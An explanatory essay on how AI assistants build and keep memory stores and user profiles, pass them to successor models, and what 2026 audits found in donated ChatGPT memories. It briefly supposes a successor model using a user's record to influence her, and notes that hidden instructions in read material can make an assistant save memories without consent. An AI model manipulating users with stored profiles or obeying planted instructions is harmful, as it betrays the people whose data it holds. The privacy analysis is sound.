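# Persistent memory and user profiles in AI assistants, and what later models could do with them

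## What assistant memory is and why it outlasts the model

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs built around a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. At first, nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. In 2024 and 2025 the companies added memory, so an assistant now keeps notes about its user, draws on their earlier conversations and, with permission, reads outside services such as email and calendars. ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

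The company keeps these records in a database separate from the model, so when it replaces the model with a better one, the new model uses the same records. Someone who has used an assistant for years has therefore built up a file that is available to models that did not exist when she typed most of it.

Ana, an invented user, opens a ChatGPT account in January 2023, and her record runs to January 2028, when she is 41. The record ends in the near future because nobody can have five years of history with ChatGPT before the end of 2027. It went online on 30 November 2022, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Ana manages projects for a building firm, and most of her chats are about work, including emails to suppliers, a schedule that slipped, and a promotion that went to someone else in 2023. In the spring of 2024 she starts asking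 about heart palpitations. Her tests come back normal, but she keeps asking, mostly late at night. In 2025 she lends money to her younger sister, Marta, and they quarrel over it. In 2026 she connects her email and calendar. She also separates from her husband that year, and the assistant helps her with the lease, the budget and several messages to him that she never sends.

### How a fixed model can seem to remember

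A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These numbers stay fixed after release, even as the model answers users. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey comparing memory in brains and AI systems, describes such models as natively stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one use to the next.

Anything else the model uses must be in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. This includes earlier messages in the same chat. When Ana sends her fourth message, the software sends the model her first three again, along with the replies to them, and adds the new message at the end. When she starts a new chat, the window is empty.

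Memory features add information about the user to that empty window. The provider keeps a memory store, a database outside the model's weights that holds Ana's past conversations and a condensed description of her. If she opens a new chat and types "Should I go on Sunday?", the model may receive the company's standing instructions, a note that Ana fell out with her sister Marta over a loan, a passage from last week about a birthday lunch, and then her question. The answer can mention Marta by name, which looks to Ana like recollection. A model released that morning could give the same answer, because all the necessary information is in the text it receives.

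OpenAI published a real comparison of this kind in June 2026 in *Dreaming*, its announcement of a new memory system. A user asks what to buy in order to use automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes, recommends one particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both kinds of flash the user owns. OpenAI picked the example, so it is poor evidence of how much memory helps on an average day, but it clearly shows how the same question can get a different answer when the surrounding text changes.

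One obstacle to giving the model everything Ana has ever written is length. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. If Ana and the assistant together produce 600 words a day, they will produce about 1.1 million words in five years, or nearly 1.5 million tokens. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's main models in ChatGPT, accepted up to 128,000 tokens of input on most paid plans and 272,000 on the Pro plan. Ana's history would be more than eleven times the smaller limit and more than five times the larger one.

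Context windows are getting larger, but their size is not the only obstacle to using them as memory. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing what AI systems have stored, describes two more: models often neglect material in the middle of a long text, and in the standard design computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that a long prompt cannot serve as durable memory, because a model may not find a fact even when it is in the window.

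Designers keep the record outside the model and fetch parts of it when needed. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* describes an early published design, MemGPT, which splits memory much as an operating system does, into a small main context that the model works in and a large external store. The system saves conversations in the store. When a question comes up, the model retrieves the relevant pieces and adds them to its context, next to the latest exchanges and a summary that it rewrites as the conversation grows. OpenAI describes its own system only in outline. According to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant looks for context in a person's history when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every reply.

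A memory system that fetches only a few passages can still keep the rest. *Always-On Agents* describes one system that flags the important parts of a history in a light index, keeps every raw page, and assembles the context anew for each request. With such a store, how much of Ana's record gets used depends on how well the current model and its search tools can find what is relevant to a question. A better model would get more out of the same pages, even if Ana added nothing.

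### Weights, chat history, profile and connected accounts

When people say "the AI knows me", they can mean any of four things, which behave differently when someone deletes something or the provider changes the model.

All users share the same weights. These contain what the model learned in training, such as grammar, facts and habits of reply, but no entry for Ana. Chen, Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They argue that systems now remember users on purpose while in service, so researchers can no longer treat memorisation as a property of the weights alone. Stored memories can enter the weights only through training. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, so some of Ana's sentences could become training material for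 a later model. But training blends them with an enormous amount of other text, so the model would recall Marta's loan far less reliably from its weights than from a database record.

Chat history is the full text of Ana's past conversations as the provider stores it. It includes her spelling mistakes, the hour she wrote and the drafts to her husband. Nobody has selected or interpreted any of it.

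A user profile condenses a person's chats into short saved memories, written summaries, and traits the system has inferred. An essay on AI agents in Tech Policy Press describes the typical stored memory as a discrete inference about the user, written in ordinary language and used as context for later requests. In Ana's case, one entry might read "worries about her heart; tests normal". A program, not Ana, would have written those words, and they could be wrong or out of date.

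The profile is only part of the record, though people easily mistake it for the whole, partly because it is what the settings page displays. OpenAI keeps saved memories separately from chat history, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat untouched. The summary users can inspect is high-level and may leave things out. If someone turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats that are still there. I think this last point is the most revealing, because it shows that a profile can be replaced as long as the history exists. A later model could write its own description of Ana instead of accepting the old one.

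Connected accounts are outside services, such as email, calendars or files, that Ana lets the assistant read or act in. Her messages stay with her email provider, but her permission gives the assistant access to things she never typed into a chat, including what other people wrote to her. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's dots, agents that run continuously and act without waiting for a prompt, watch connected email and calendars for changes the user may have missed. With permission, they also sign in to websites using credentials from a password manager, and they can pay for purchases if the user confirms each payment. According to the dpa-AFX news report *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), dots can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, and they use earlier conversations to remember preferences.

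Agents use the store and the accounts together. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought some weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. For that it needs a record of the purchase, some idea of what the user would want, and access to the shop's site. Agents also keep notes on unfinished work. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes the state of current tasks, along with lasting information about the user, among the records that preserve continuity, because an interrupted job would otherwise have to start again.

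### The model changes and the store stays

A successor model is a later, more capable model that receives the memory store built up under an earlier one. At OpenAI such handovers are routine and quick. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models from its consumer apps. According to release notes quoted the next day by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), conversations begun with an older model would switch automatically to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, its conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. When GPT-6 came out in the autumn, people who had chosen "Latest" in the model menu moved to it, while those who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed there, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

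Ana opened a chat about Marta with GPT-4o, the default model in early 2025. If she had a paid plan and let OpenAI choose the model, the chat would have passed to GPT-5, then GPT-5.5, then GPT-6 in less than two years. What she wrote in it would have stayed the same.

OpenAI presents this continuity as a service, and for most purposes it is one. Its *What to expect when models change* reassures users that past conversations can carry over to newer models, including what they have shared about their interests, preferences or goals, so that the new model can stay attentive to what they have already said. Without the store, Ana would have to explain her job and her family again after every release. The store also gives a new model valuable information about its users that came from their conversations with earlier models.

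Permissions also carry over to later models, because Ana connected her email to an account that persists when the model is replaced. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains where old conversations and custom assistants go, but doesn't mention users having to agree to memory again or reconnect their apps. A permission that Ana gave in 2026, with the abilities of a 2026 model in mind, would apparently still be in force in 2028 unless she withdrew it.

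Users' trust is less certain to carry over. After the GPT-5 launch, Willison found that the biggest complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum was the loss of GPT-4o. OpenAI concedes that people get used to how one model responds and can feel frustrated or disappointed when it is retired, especially if it helped them through stressful moments. Some users, then, were attached to a particular model's manner, and that attachment didn't automatically transfer to a successor with all the same notes. Total use still rose, from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to 800 million in October, according to figures compiled by IT之家. But those totals can hide many people who left or began to confide less. I suspect that most everyday trust, the readiness to keep typing into the same box, survives a change of model, and that more personal trust often doesn't.

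Not every replacement is an upgrade for every user. During the GPT-6 rollout, free users and those on the low-cost Go plan received GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and cheapest model of its family. Paying users who reach a usage limit may be moved temporarily to another model. Several models of different strength can therefore use one person's record within a week. Over the years, though, the models clearly get stronger, and the record can also pass to a new owner or be used for a new purpose.

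Memory is more than a convenience because a model may use what someone said long after they said it. Ana told a 2024 model about her palpitations, and any sense she had of the risk was based on what that model could do. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke enthusiastically of "AI systems that get to know you over your life". Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, objects that hardly anyone knows another person in this way. A doctor, a colleague and a sister each know only part of someone's life, which limits how much influence any one of them can have. Some spouses and old friends do know nearly everything, and people are mostly glad of it. But an assistant's model, unlike a spouse, can be replaced overnight by a much more capable one with the same memories.

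What could a more capable successor do with a record like Ana's, above all to influence her? And what would change under a retention limit, a rule requiring the provider to delete such records after a set time? In a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Joshua Joseph and Kevin Frazier argue that whoever decides what is remembered, and for how long, shapes "the balance of power between individuals and corporations". A provider could apply a retention limit to a database because a database, unlike the weights, has entries under Ana's name that someone can find and remove. With a one-year limit on her chats, the model answering her in January 2028 would have no conversation about the palpitations, the loan or the first months of the separation, though it might still have the line in her profile about her heart.

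## How chats and connected accounts become a stored profile

In March 2025 Ana asks ChatGPT to help her write to her sister. She types, "I lent Marta two thousand in January and she acts as if it never happened." She doesn't ask the assistant to remember this, and by the summer she has forgotten typing it. Yet the loan may well still be in her profile at the end of 2026, and it may affect ChatGPT's answers when she asks about a family lunch or her budget.

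The software takes in what Ana writes, selects the parts that might matter later, condenses them, stores the result, and adds some of it to the text a model receives in a new chat. OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT does this twice since it introduced memory in 2024, so what happened to Ana's remark would have depended on the year.

### From a remark to a profile entry

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. The model could add a short note to the list during a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that it relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In spring 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined such a list and described it in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on his blog Embrace The Red. The notes were dated single sentences, for example that the user lives in Seattle. According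 to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, they were not linked to specific conversations, so a note didn't include anything else the user had said at the time.

Ana's remark contained no such cue, so under this system it would probably have stayed in her chat history, and her next chat would have started without it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added background synthesis, which it calls dreaming. An automatic process read a user's past chats and wrote notes from them, even if the user had never typed "remember". It also covered old conversations. When Rehberger extracted his profile weeks after the launch, it had entries about things he had asked in late 2023. Ana's remark was a month old when dreaming began, so the new process could have recorded it even though the earlier system had not saved it.

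Rehberger saw the profile by asking ChatGPT to print the text it received at the start of a new chat. The text included the saved memories and sections on how the user likes answers, topics from past conversations, and the user as a person. Another section listed about 40 recent chats, each with a time, a short title and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies. The last section listed facts that nobody had typed, including the age of the account, the type of device, the local hour and the number of days the user had been active that month. Rehberger cautions that the model may have garbled some of this, although he got similar results from two accounts.

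In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) used a similar prompt and published parts of his own profile. One entry reads "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". It lists as evidence pelican jokes, fictional pelican scenarios and questions about migration, all from the summer and autumn of 2024. The profile also rates the exchanges themselves, classing 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

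Condensing a remark changes it. Ana's remark might become "User lent money to her sister Marta in early 2025 and feels hurt that Marta ignores it". This summary omits the amount and turns a feeling she only implied into a stated fact, and a later reader can't tell whether she was furious or half joking.

The system rebuilt in June 2026 relies on background synthesis alone, whereas the earlier version used it only to supplement the saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The system also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Ana's entry might likewise change from describing a recent loan to describing an old quarrel.

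OpenAI reports that it cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, this let the company extend dreaming to free accounts for the first time, and it gave paying users more memory capacity. Background synthesis went from a paid feature to a standard one in little more than a year.

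The range of material has grown too. By late October 2026, OpenAI listed past chats, saved memories, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing directions the user writes) among the possible sources. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history. Ana can keep a conversation out by opening a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless she later saves it. But that only helps if she knows beforehand that she will type something she doesn't want stored.

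### How an entry gets back into a conversation

A provider can put the same summary into every new chat, or it can let the model search old chats when a question calls for it. In 2025 ChatGPT apparently did only the first. Rehberger asked it three times about specific, one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and it had no information about them. If the summary had left out the loan and the chat about it was no longer among Ana's 40 or so most recent, ChatGPT could not have used it.

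ChatGPT now searches past conversations as well as using the summary. *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (Devicebase, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that ChatGPT had become faster at searching them for the right context. Suppose Ana asks in December 2026 who should sit next to whom at her father's birthday dinner. The model can learn from the summary that she and Marta have quarrelled. It can then search for Marta's name and find the March 2025 message, with the sum, the month and Ana's exact words, even if the summary left them out.

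Below the answer, ChatGPT may list the chats, notes, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete. If Ana selects "Don't mention this again", the loan should come up less often, but her original message remains. ChatGPT can also use remembered details in its web searches, for example by adding a user's location or diet to a search for restaurants.

Anthropic built the same combination in the opposite order, starting with search. When Claude first gained access to old chats, in August 2025, it searched them only on request. According to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, a company spokesperson said Claude would not build a user profile. A later version wrote a summary of the user's chats, refreshed it every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and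 memory to build on previous context* describes this as the legacy system, which a small number of organisations still use.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with notes that Claude writes during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the notes are short files, one per topic, that users can open, edit or delete. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account as soon as the next conversation. Cowork, Anthropic's tool for giving Claude longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. Memory is on by default for individual users on both free and paid plans, but searching past chats requires a paid plan.

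The clearest difference between the two designs is how Claude treats sensitive subjects. By default, it doesn't store topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can switch these on, and Claude then shows a notice whenever it saves one. It should never save certain items, even on request, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. With the default settings, Claude would leave Ana's palpitations out of her profile but could well keep the quarrel with Marta, since "the people and places in your work and life" are among the things it remembers.

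That filter applies to the notes but not to the chat history. Anthropic excludes some chats from search, including incognito chats and those in which Claude has used linked financial accounts, but it doesn't list health chats among the exclusions. On a paid plan, Ana could ask Claude what she had said about her heart in 2024, and it could find the conversations. The setting usefully stops the subject from coming up in unrelated chats, but the record still exists and a model can still read it.

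Google's Gemini also has a memory feature. It reached Italian consumer accounts around the end of April 2026, along with tools for importing chats from other assistants, according to Zon.it's *Come trasferire le chat di ChatGPT su Gemini, passo passo* (2026).

### How well ChatGPT's memory works

OpenAI tested its three systems on factual recall, following preferences, and staying current. A model can answer the factual recall prompts well only by using something the user said earlier, such as which camera she owns, and it succeeds if it uses that information correctly. In a typical preference test, a vegetarian asks for help with meal preparation and should get vegetarian suggestions. The prompts for staying current have right answers that change over time. For example, someone who has flown home from Singapore should no longer get suggestions for restaurants there.

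| Ability tested | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories with first background synthesis (2025) | Rebuilt system (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Most of these figures come from The Decoder, which gives no 2024 figure for staying current. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the 2025 figure for preference-following. Recall doubled in two years, and preference-following more than doubled. The 2026 system still failed about one in six recall tests and roughly one in four of the other tests.

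These are the company's internal evaluations, and outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's announcement omits the number of prompts, who or what graded the answers, and whether the same underlying model answered in all three cases. If each system ran with the model of its year, some of the gain came from models that were better at using the notes they had. Ana gets the better notes and the better model together, so she wouldn't notice which one helped, but the distinction matters for judging what a later model could do with an old record.

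The tests also mostly reward using a memory. A system could recall every fact correctly and still bring up the loan while helping Ana write a toast for Marta. The preference test comes closest to catching this, because OpenAI counts an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference. But Ana would have to give that instruction first, and people seldom think to do so until after an awkward moment.

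### What connected accounts add

Ana's chats give only her side of the quarrel, but her inbox also contains Marta's. Suppose Marta once emailed Ana that she had thought the money was a gift. After Ana connects her email in 2026, ChatGPT can find that message, even though Ana never mentioned it and Marta never agreed to let an assistant read it.

ChatGPT reads the mailbox through a live connection, and it can read files the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that users can browse documents in Google Drive, Dropbox and similar services from within ChatGPT without uploading them again. If Ana disconnects an account, ChatGPT loses access to it from then on.

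Some of the content will have entered the memory store by then. When ChatGPT answers a question by quoting Marta's email, the quotation becomes part of the chat, and OpenAI states that disconnecting an app doesn't delete past conversations that used its content. Memory can also draw on connected apps directly, so a fact from an email may influence later answers even if Ana never discussed it. OpenAI doesn't explain on its memory help page how much of a mailbox can enter memory this way.

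Other features store condensed accounts of things the user never typed into a chat. ChatGPT's Meetings plugin takes notes on what people say, saves a summary with action items, and then deletes the audio. Computer History, a feature for Mac computers, keeps a timeline of what the user does in selected apps and websites. It logs interactions but takes no screenshots. It is off by default, and users can inspect and delete items.

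Anthropic applies a stricter rule to financial data. Once Claude has used linked accounts from its Personal Finance feature in a chat, it is designed to save nothing from that chat to memory and to leave the chat out of later searches. OpenAI has published a different commitment for health data. It promises not to use connected medical records, Apple Health information or the conversations that draw on them to train its foundation models or target advertising.

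Connecting an account usually gives the assistant standing permission to use its data. When OpenAI launched its Health feature in the United States in July 2026, users could choose whether ChatGPT had to ask before using their data. On 14 September the company changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT can use connected health data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time. This applies unless the user has changed her general settings for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to outside services. ChatGPT still has to ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan based on that data to a running partner. OpenAI justified the change by pointing out that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking.

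Permissions elsewhere in ChatGPT follow a similar pattern. A paying user can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives. ChatGPT's browser may stay signed in to a website between tasks, but it asks before it completes a reservation or a payment. These confirmations prevent unwanted actions at sensible points, but they do little to limit what the assistant reads. To influence Ana, the assistant would only need to read about her and then talk to her.

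Each kind of connected account adds information that chats tend to lack. Email contains a dated record of purchases and agreements, and a calendar shows where Ana is supposed to be and whom she is meeting. Since September 2026, users have been able to connect several accounts to the same plugin, so the assistant can draw on Ana's work and private inboxes in a single conversation. On recent Macs, another plugin can search her text messages.

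Health and financial connections add measurements to what a user says in chats. Ana, for example, tells the assistant about palpitations and bad nights. Connected health records could include her laboratory results and medication, and data from her phone or watch could include her sleep. A model could then compare how she felt with what doctors and devices recorded. That might reassure her, and it is one of the better arguments for connecting these sources. The sleep data would also show which nights she barely slept.

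OpenAI's Finances feature, available in the United States, reads the bank and investment accounts that users connect, and users can add a credit report from Experian. The report updates monthly and can trigger an alert about a new credit inquiry, account or address. If Ana lived in the United States and connected everything, her bank record would show the payment to Marta, with the date and the amount that the profile entry had left out. A new address on her credit report could reveal that she had moved out of the marital home, even if she had never written about the separation.

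Agents combine these sources. In November 2026 OpenAI extended Health to its dots. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) gives examples in which a dot suggests a new time for a workout when a meeting gets in the way, or reminds the user about preventive care based on her medical records. To detect the workout conflict, the dot needs both her calendar and her fitness plan.

### Moving a profile to another assistant

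Ana can also give her record to a different company. In 2026 the providers made this much easier, because someone with years of history in one assistant has a strong reason not to try another. Google's *ICYMI* describes two ways for new Gemini users to transfer their history, each of which moves quite different information.

One way to transfer a profile between assistants is through a summary. Ana pastes a prompt written by Google into ChatGPT, gets a description of her preferences, and pastes that into Gemini, which uses it in later conversations. If ChatGPT has wrongly concluded that Ana is careless with money, that conclusion can reach Gemini as a plain statement, without the chats needed to check it. But Ana can read the summary and delete anything she likes before pasting it into Gemini.

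The other way is to move the whole chat history. Ana requests an export from ChatGPT, which can take up to seven days, and downloads a compressed file through a link that expires after 24 hours. She then uploads the file to Gemini, which can take up to a day to process it. Her old conversations appear in Gemini's side panel, marked with an icon. According to Zon.it, only the text transfers, so attachments and generated images stay behind. Google, which had no part in the original conversation, would receive her remark about the loan exactly as she typed it.

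The import works with personal Google accounts but not with work, school or supervised ones. Google announced the tools on 26 March 2026, and its Italian blog offered them to consumers in Italy a month later. Zon.it found a claim in an article from around September that the chat import was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but it found no official statement that settled the matter.

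Claude also has a built-in way to import and export memories, which Anthropic describes as experimental. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, calls the switch simple for people who know where to look. Users can also take Claude's notes elsewhere or keep them as a backup.

Moving between two ChatGPT accounts is harder. Tom's Guide's *Your ChatGPT history is worth saving* describes a workaround in which the user uploads the exported conversations to a new chat. ChatGPT can consult them within that chat, but the upload doesn't recreate the old conversations or transfer memories and custom instructions.

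Exporting makes a copy, so OpenAI still has Ana's history after she gives it to Google. The file on her computer is a third copy, and Tom's Guide advises treating it like any other confidential document. Portability is good for Ana because she can leave a provider she dislikes without starting again. It also means her record can reach a stronger model before her own provider releases one.

### Where the notes go wrong

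Saved memories often became outdated. In an FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, OpenAI admits that the old list could contain both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", with nothing to show which was still true. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the rebuilt system, a user at home in California asks for takeaway food that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT, relying on an old note about a trip, suggests places in Singapore that serve prata and dim sum at 5:19 in the morning.

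Automatic revision fixes this case but can introduce a different error. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July is at worst out of date by August. But if the process rewrites the note to say she went, and she had cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the profile now records a trip that never happened. Revision can also miss changes. If Marta repays Ana's loan in cash, the sisters make up, and Ana never mentions it because the problem is solved, the profile would still describe them as quarrelling. People consult an assistant more about problems than about their resolution, so a profile built from chats is likely to make a person's life look worse than it is.

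Some users objected to automatic revision for the opposite reason, that it interfered with notes they wanted to keep fixed. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer", a set of stable instructions for how ChatGPT should work. A summary that keeps changing with new chats can't reliably serve that purpose. Users can return to the old list where OpenAI offers the option, and OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything a person always wants remembered.

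The model can also draw false conclusions from true material. When Rehberger asked for an overview of what ChatGPT had received, it reported three "memory-wipe events" that had never occurred. He thinks the model inferred them from recent chats in which he had discussed memory. The profile's confidence labels gave little help in separating sound entries from guesses, because every one he saw was "high". Outsiders can also create false entries by hiding instructions in material the assistant reads, which can make it save a memory without the user's consent.

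Accurate notes cause trouble when an assistant uses them in the wrong context. Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked it to put her in a pelican costume. The picture included a large background sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. ChatGPT's response attributed the sign partly to his having mentioned being there before. Another time, he was testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, and had to start again when he realised that it had access to his location from earlier chats.

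The sign did no harm, and one further message removed it. Willison objected to losing control over what ChatGPT used about him. He had been able to read and prune the old list of notes, but the new profile affected his results without his seeing it. In August 2025 OpenAI added what he had asked for, a project whose memory stays separate from the rest. Ana could keep everything about Marta in such a project, though she probably wouldn't think to organize her family quarrels that way.

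Users can now see more of their profiles than Willison could, because the 2026 system has a summary page that they can correct. But the page, like the list of sources under an answer, can be incomplete. Ana would notice a wrong entry if it appeared on the page or produced an odd reply. A wrong entry that was missing from the page and only made the assistant a little more cautious about her sister could stay for years. A few bloggers' experiences can't show how common such entries are.

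## What audits have found in stored profiles

Rehberger and Willison each examined their own profiles. To find out what ChatGPT stores about users in general, researchers need records from many people. Three audits from 2026 rely on files that volunteers exported from ChatGPT and donated. At the start of that year, these exports still showed each saved memory alongside the message that had prompted it.

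*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and almost three-quarters were men. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them, an average of about 32 each.

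The other two audits share a pool of donors. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memories from 766 users. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for health information in 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users, and in the memories of the 766 who had any. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that both sets of files came from 1,252 people they recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The two audits probably counted many of the same entries, so their agreement is weak evidence about other users. Only the study by Dash and colleagues, which used different donors, offers an independent comparison.

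### Who asked for the entries, and what most of them say

ChatGPT saved most entries in the audits without being asked, as it did with Ana's loan. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". Such words appeared in only 84 cases, or 4%, so ChatGPT apparently wrote the other 96% without a request. Zaman and Hoque got 95% from a similar search that also caught misspellings and phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Garimella used a language model instead and got 99.4%. Since the last two figures come from the same donors, the gap between them must be mostly due to method.

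OpenAI said on its help page that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Users may welcome some of these entries, as when someone who mentions that she is vegetarian doesn't have to repeat it. None of the auditors asked the donors which entries they would have wanted.

According to Garimella, about 65% of entries contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as wanting short replies in bullet points. Names appear in 14.6% of entries, jobs or other economic details in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. Only 29 entries include a postcode or street address.

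Dash and colleagues classed 28% of their entries as containing personal data, as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Names appear in about 41% of those, or roughly 12% of all entries, which is close to Garimella's figure from a different group of people. The share is larger when counted by person. In the published version of the study, 59 of the 65 users had at least one entry with personal data, and there were 575 such entries in total.

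### Health and other sensitive entries

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Dash and colleagues found such data in 151 entries (7%), belonging to 35 of the 65 users. Most of it was about health. At the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details like these unless the user asked.

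Garimella reports a much smaller figure, 0.7%, because it counts fewer kinds of entries. The figure covers information OpenAI had singled out as especially sensitive, such as passwords, account details and medical records, and signs of problems like addiction, domestic violence or a mental-health crisis. A note that Ana worries about her heart would be health data under the GDPR, but probably not highly sensitive by Garimella's definition.

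The narrower group contains 84 entries from 46 people, so about 6% of users with memories had at least one. Twenty-three are detailed medical disclosures, including a list of six drugs with most of the doses. One entry contains a database username and password that a student had typed while getting help with homework. Another records that someone had fallen behind on a mortgage and might lose the property. ChatGPT had kept these details even though they weren't needed for later chats about other things.

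Chats contain far more health information than memories do because there are so many more chats. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21% of conversations, using a broad definition. The largest group, about 40%, is people giving their age, sex or job while asking a health question, and another quarter is about diet, exercise or sleep. Symptoms make up 16%, and stigmatised conditions such as HIV or addiction make up 8%. They also told their labelling model to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a nursing student's homework could count as a disclosure.

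### Do passing symptoms become lasting traits?

Zaman and Hoque's most serious claim is that memory selectively records temporary symptoms as permanent traits. If they are right, Ana's profile could still describe her as someone with heart trouble years after her palpitations stopped, and a later model would have little evidence that this was wrong.

The paper's own counts don't support the word "selectively". Symptoms make up 16% of the health disclosures in chats but only 4% of those in memory, and stigmatised conditions fall from 8% to 5%. The privacy risk is high, for example because the text names a clinic or a stigmatised condition, in 3.62% of conversations (6,532) and 3.63% of memory records (256). Most of the health disclosures in memory (62%) are background such as age and occupation.

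Zaman and Hoque also report health information in 41% of memory records, twice the share in chats. But their risk scores contradict this, because about 82% of the records received the lowest score, which their instructions reserve for text without personal health data. By that measure, at most 18% of the records contain health information, slightly less than in the chats.

The example entries don't help much either. One describes a user with a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever. To protect the donors, Zaman and Hoque had a language model replace identifying details in the examples. They don't print the original message beside the entry, so a reader can't tell whether this user had been coughing for days or for years. A proper test would compare each symptom in the messages with its stored entry and count how often words like "today" or "this week" were dropped. Zaman and Hoque had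 the messages for this, but used them only to check whether the user had asked for the memory.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Even if ChatGPT saved fewer symptoms than people mentioned, any note it did save about a passing condition, such as "User has heart palpitations", would stay unchanged in the older list after the condition ended, like other notes there.

### Wishes, fears and beliefs

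Besides facts about people, Dash and colleagues looked for entries about what people think, want and feel. They used seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's mental states. Using GPT-4o to label the entries, they found at least one of these categories in 52% of them, and 97% of the users with memories had at least one such entry. One entry describes the user as fearing failure, particularly when making major career decisions.

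| Category | Share of psychological entries | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Desires, including preferences and goals | 73% | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intentions | 16% | Wants to focus on improving self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14% | Has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family |
| Beliefs, including values and self-image | 11% | Relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short |
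| Knowledge | 7% | Did not know what a Gantt chart was, and learned |
| Perceptions and experiences | 7% | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down |
| Non-literal language | 2% | Says their hair looks like a basket of bananas |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an entry can belong to several categories.

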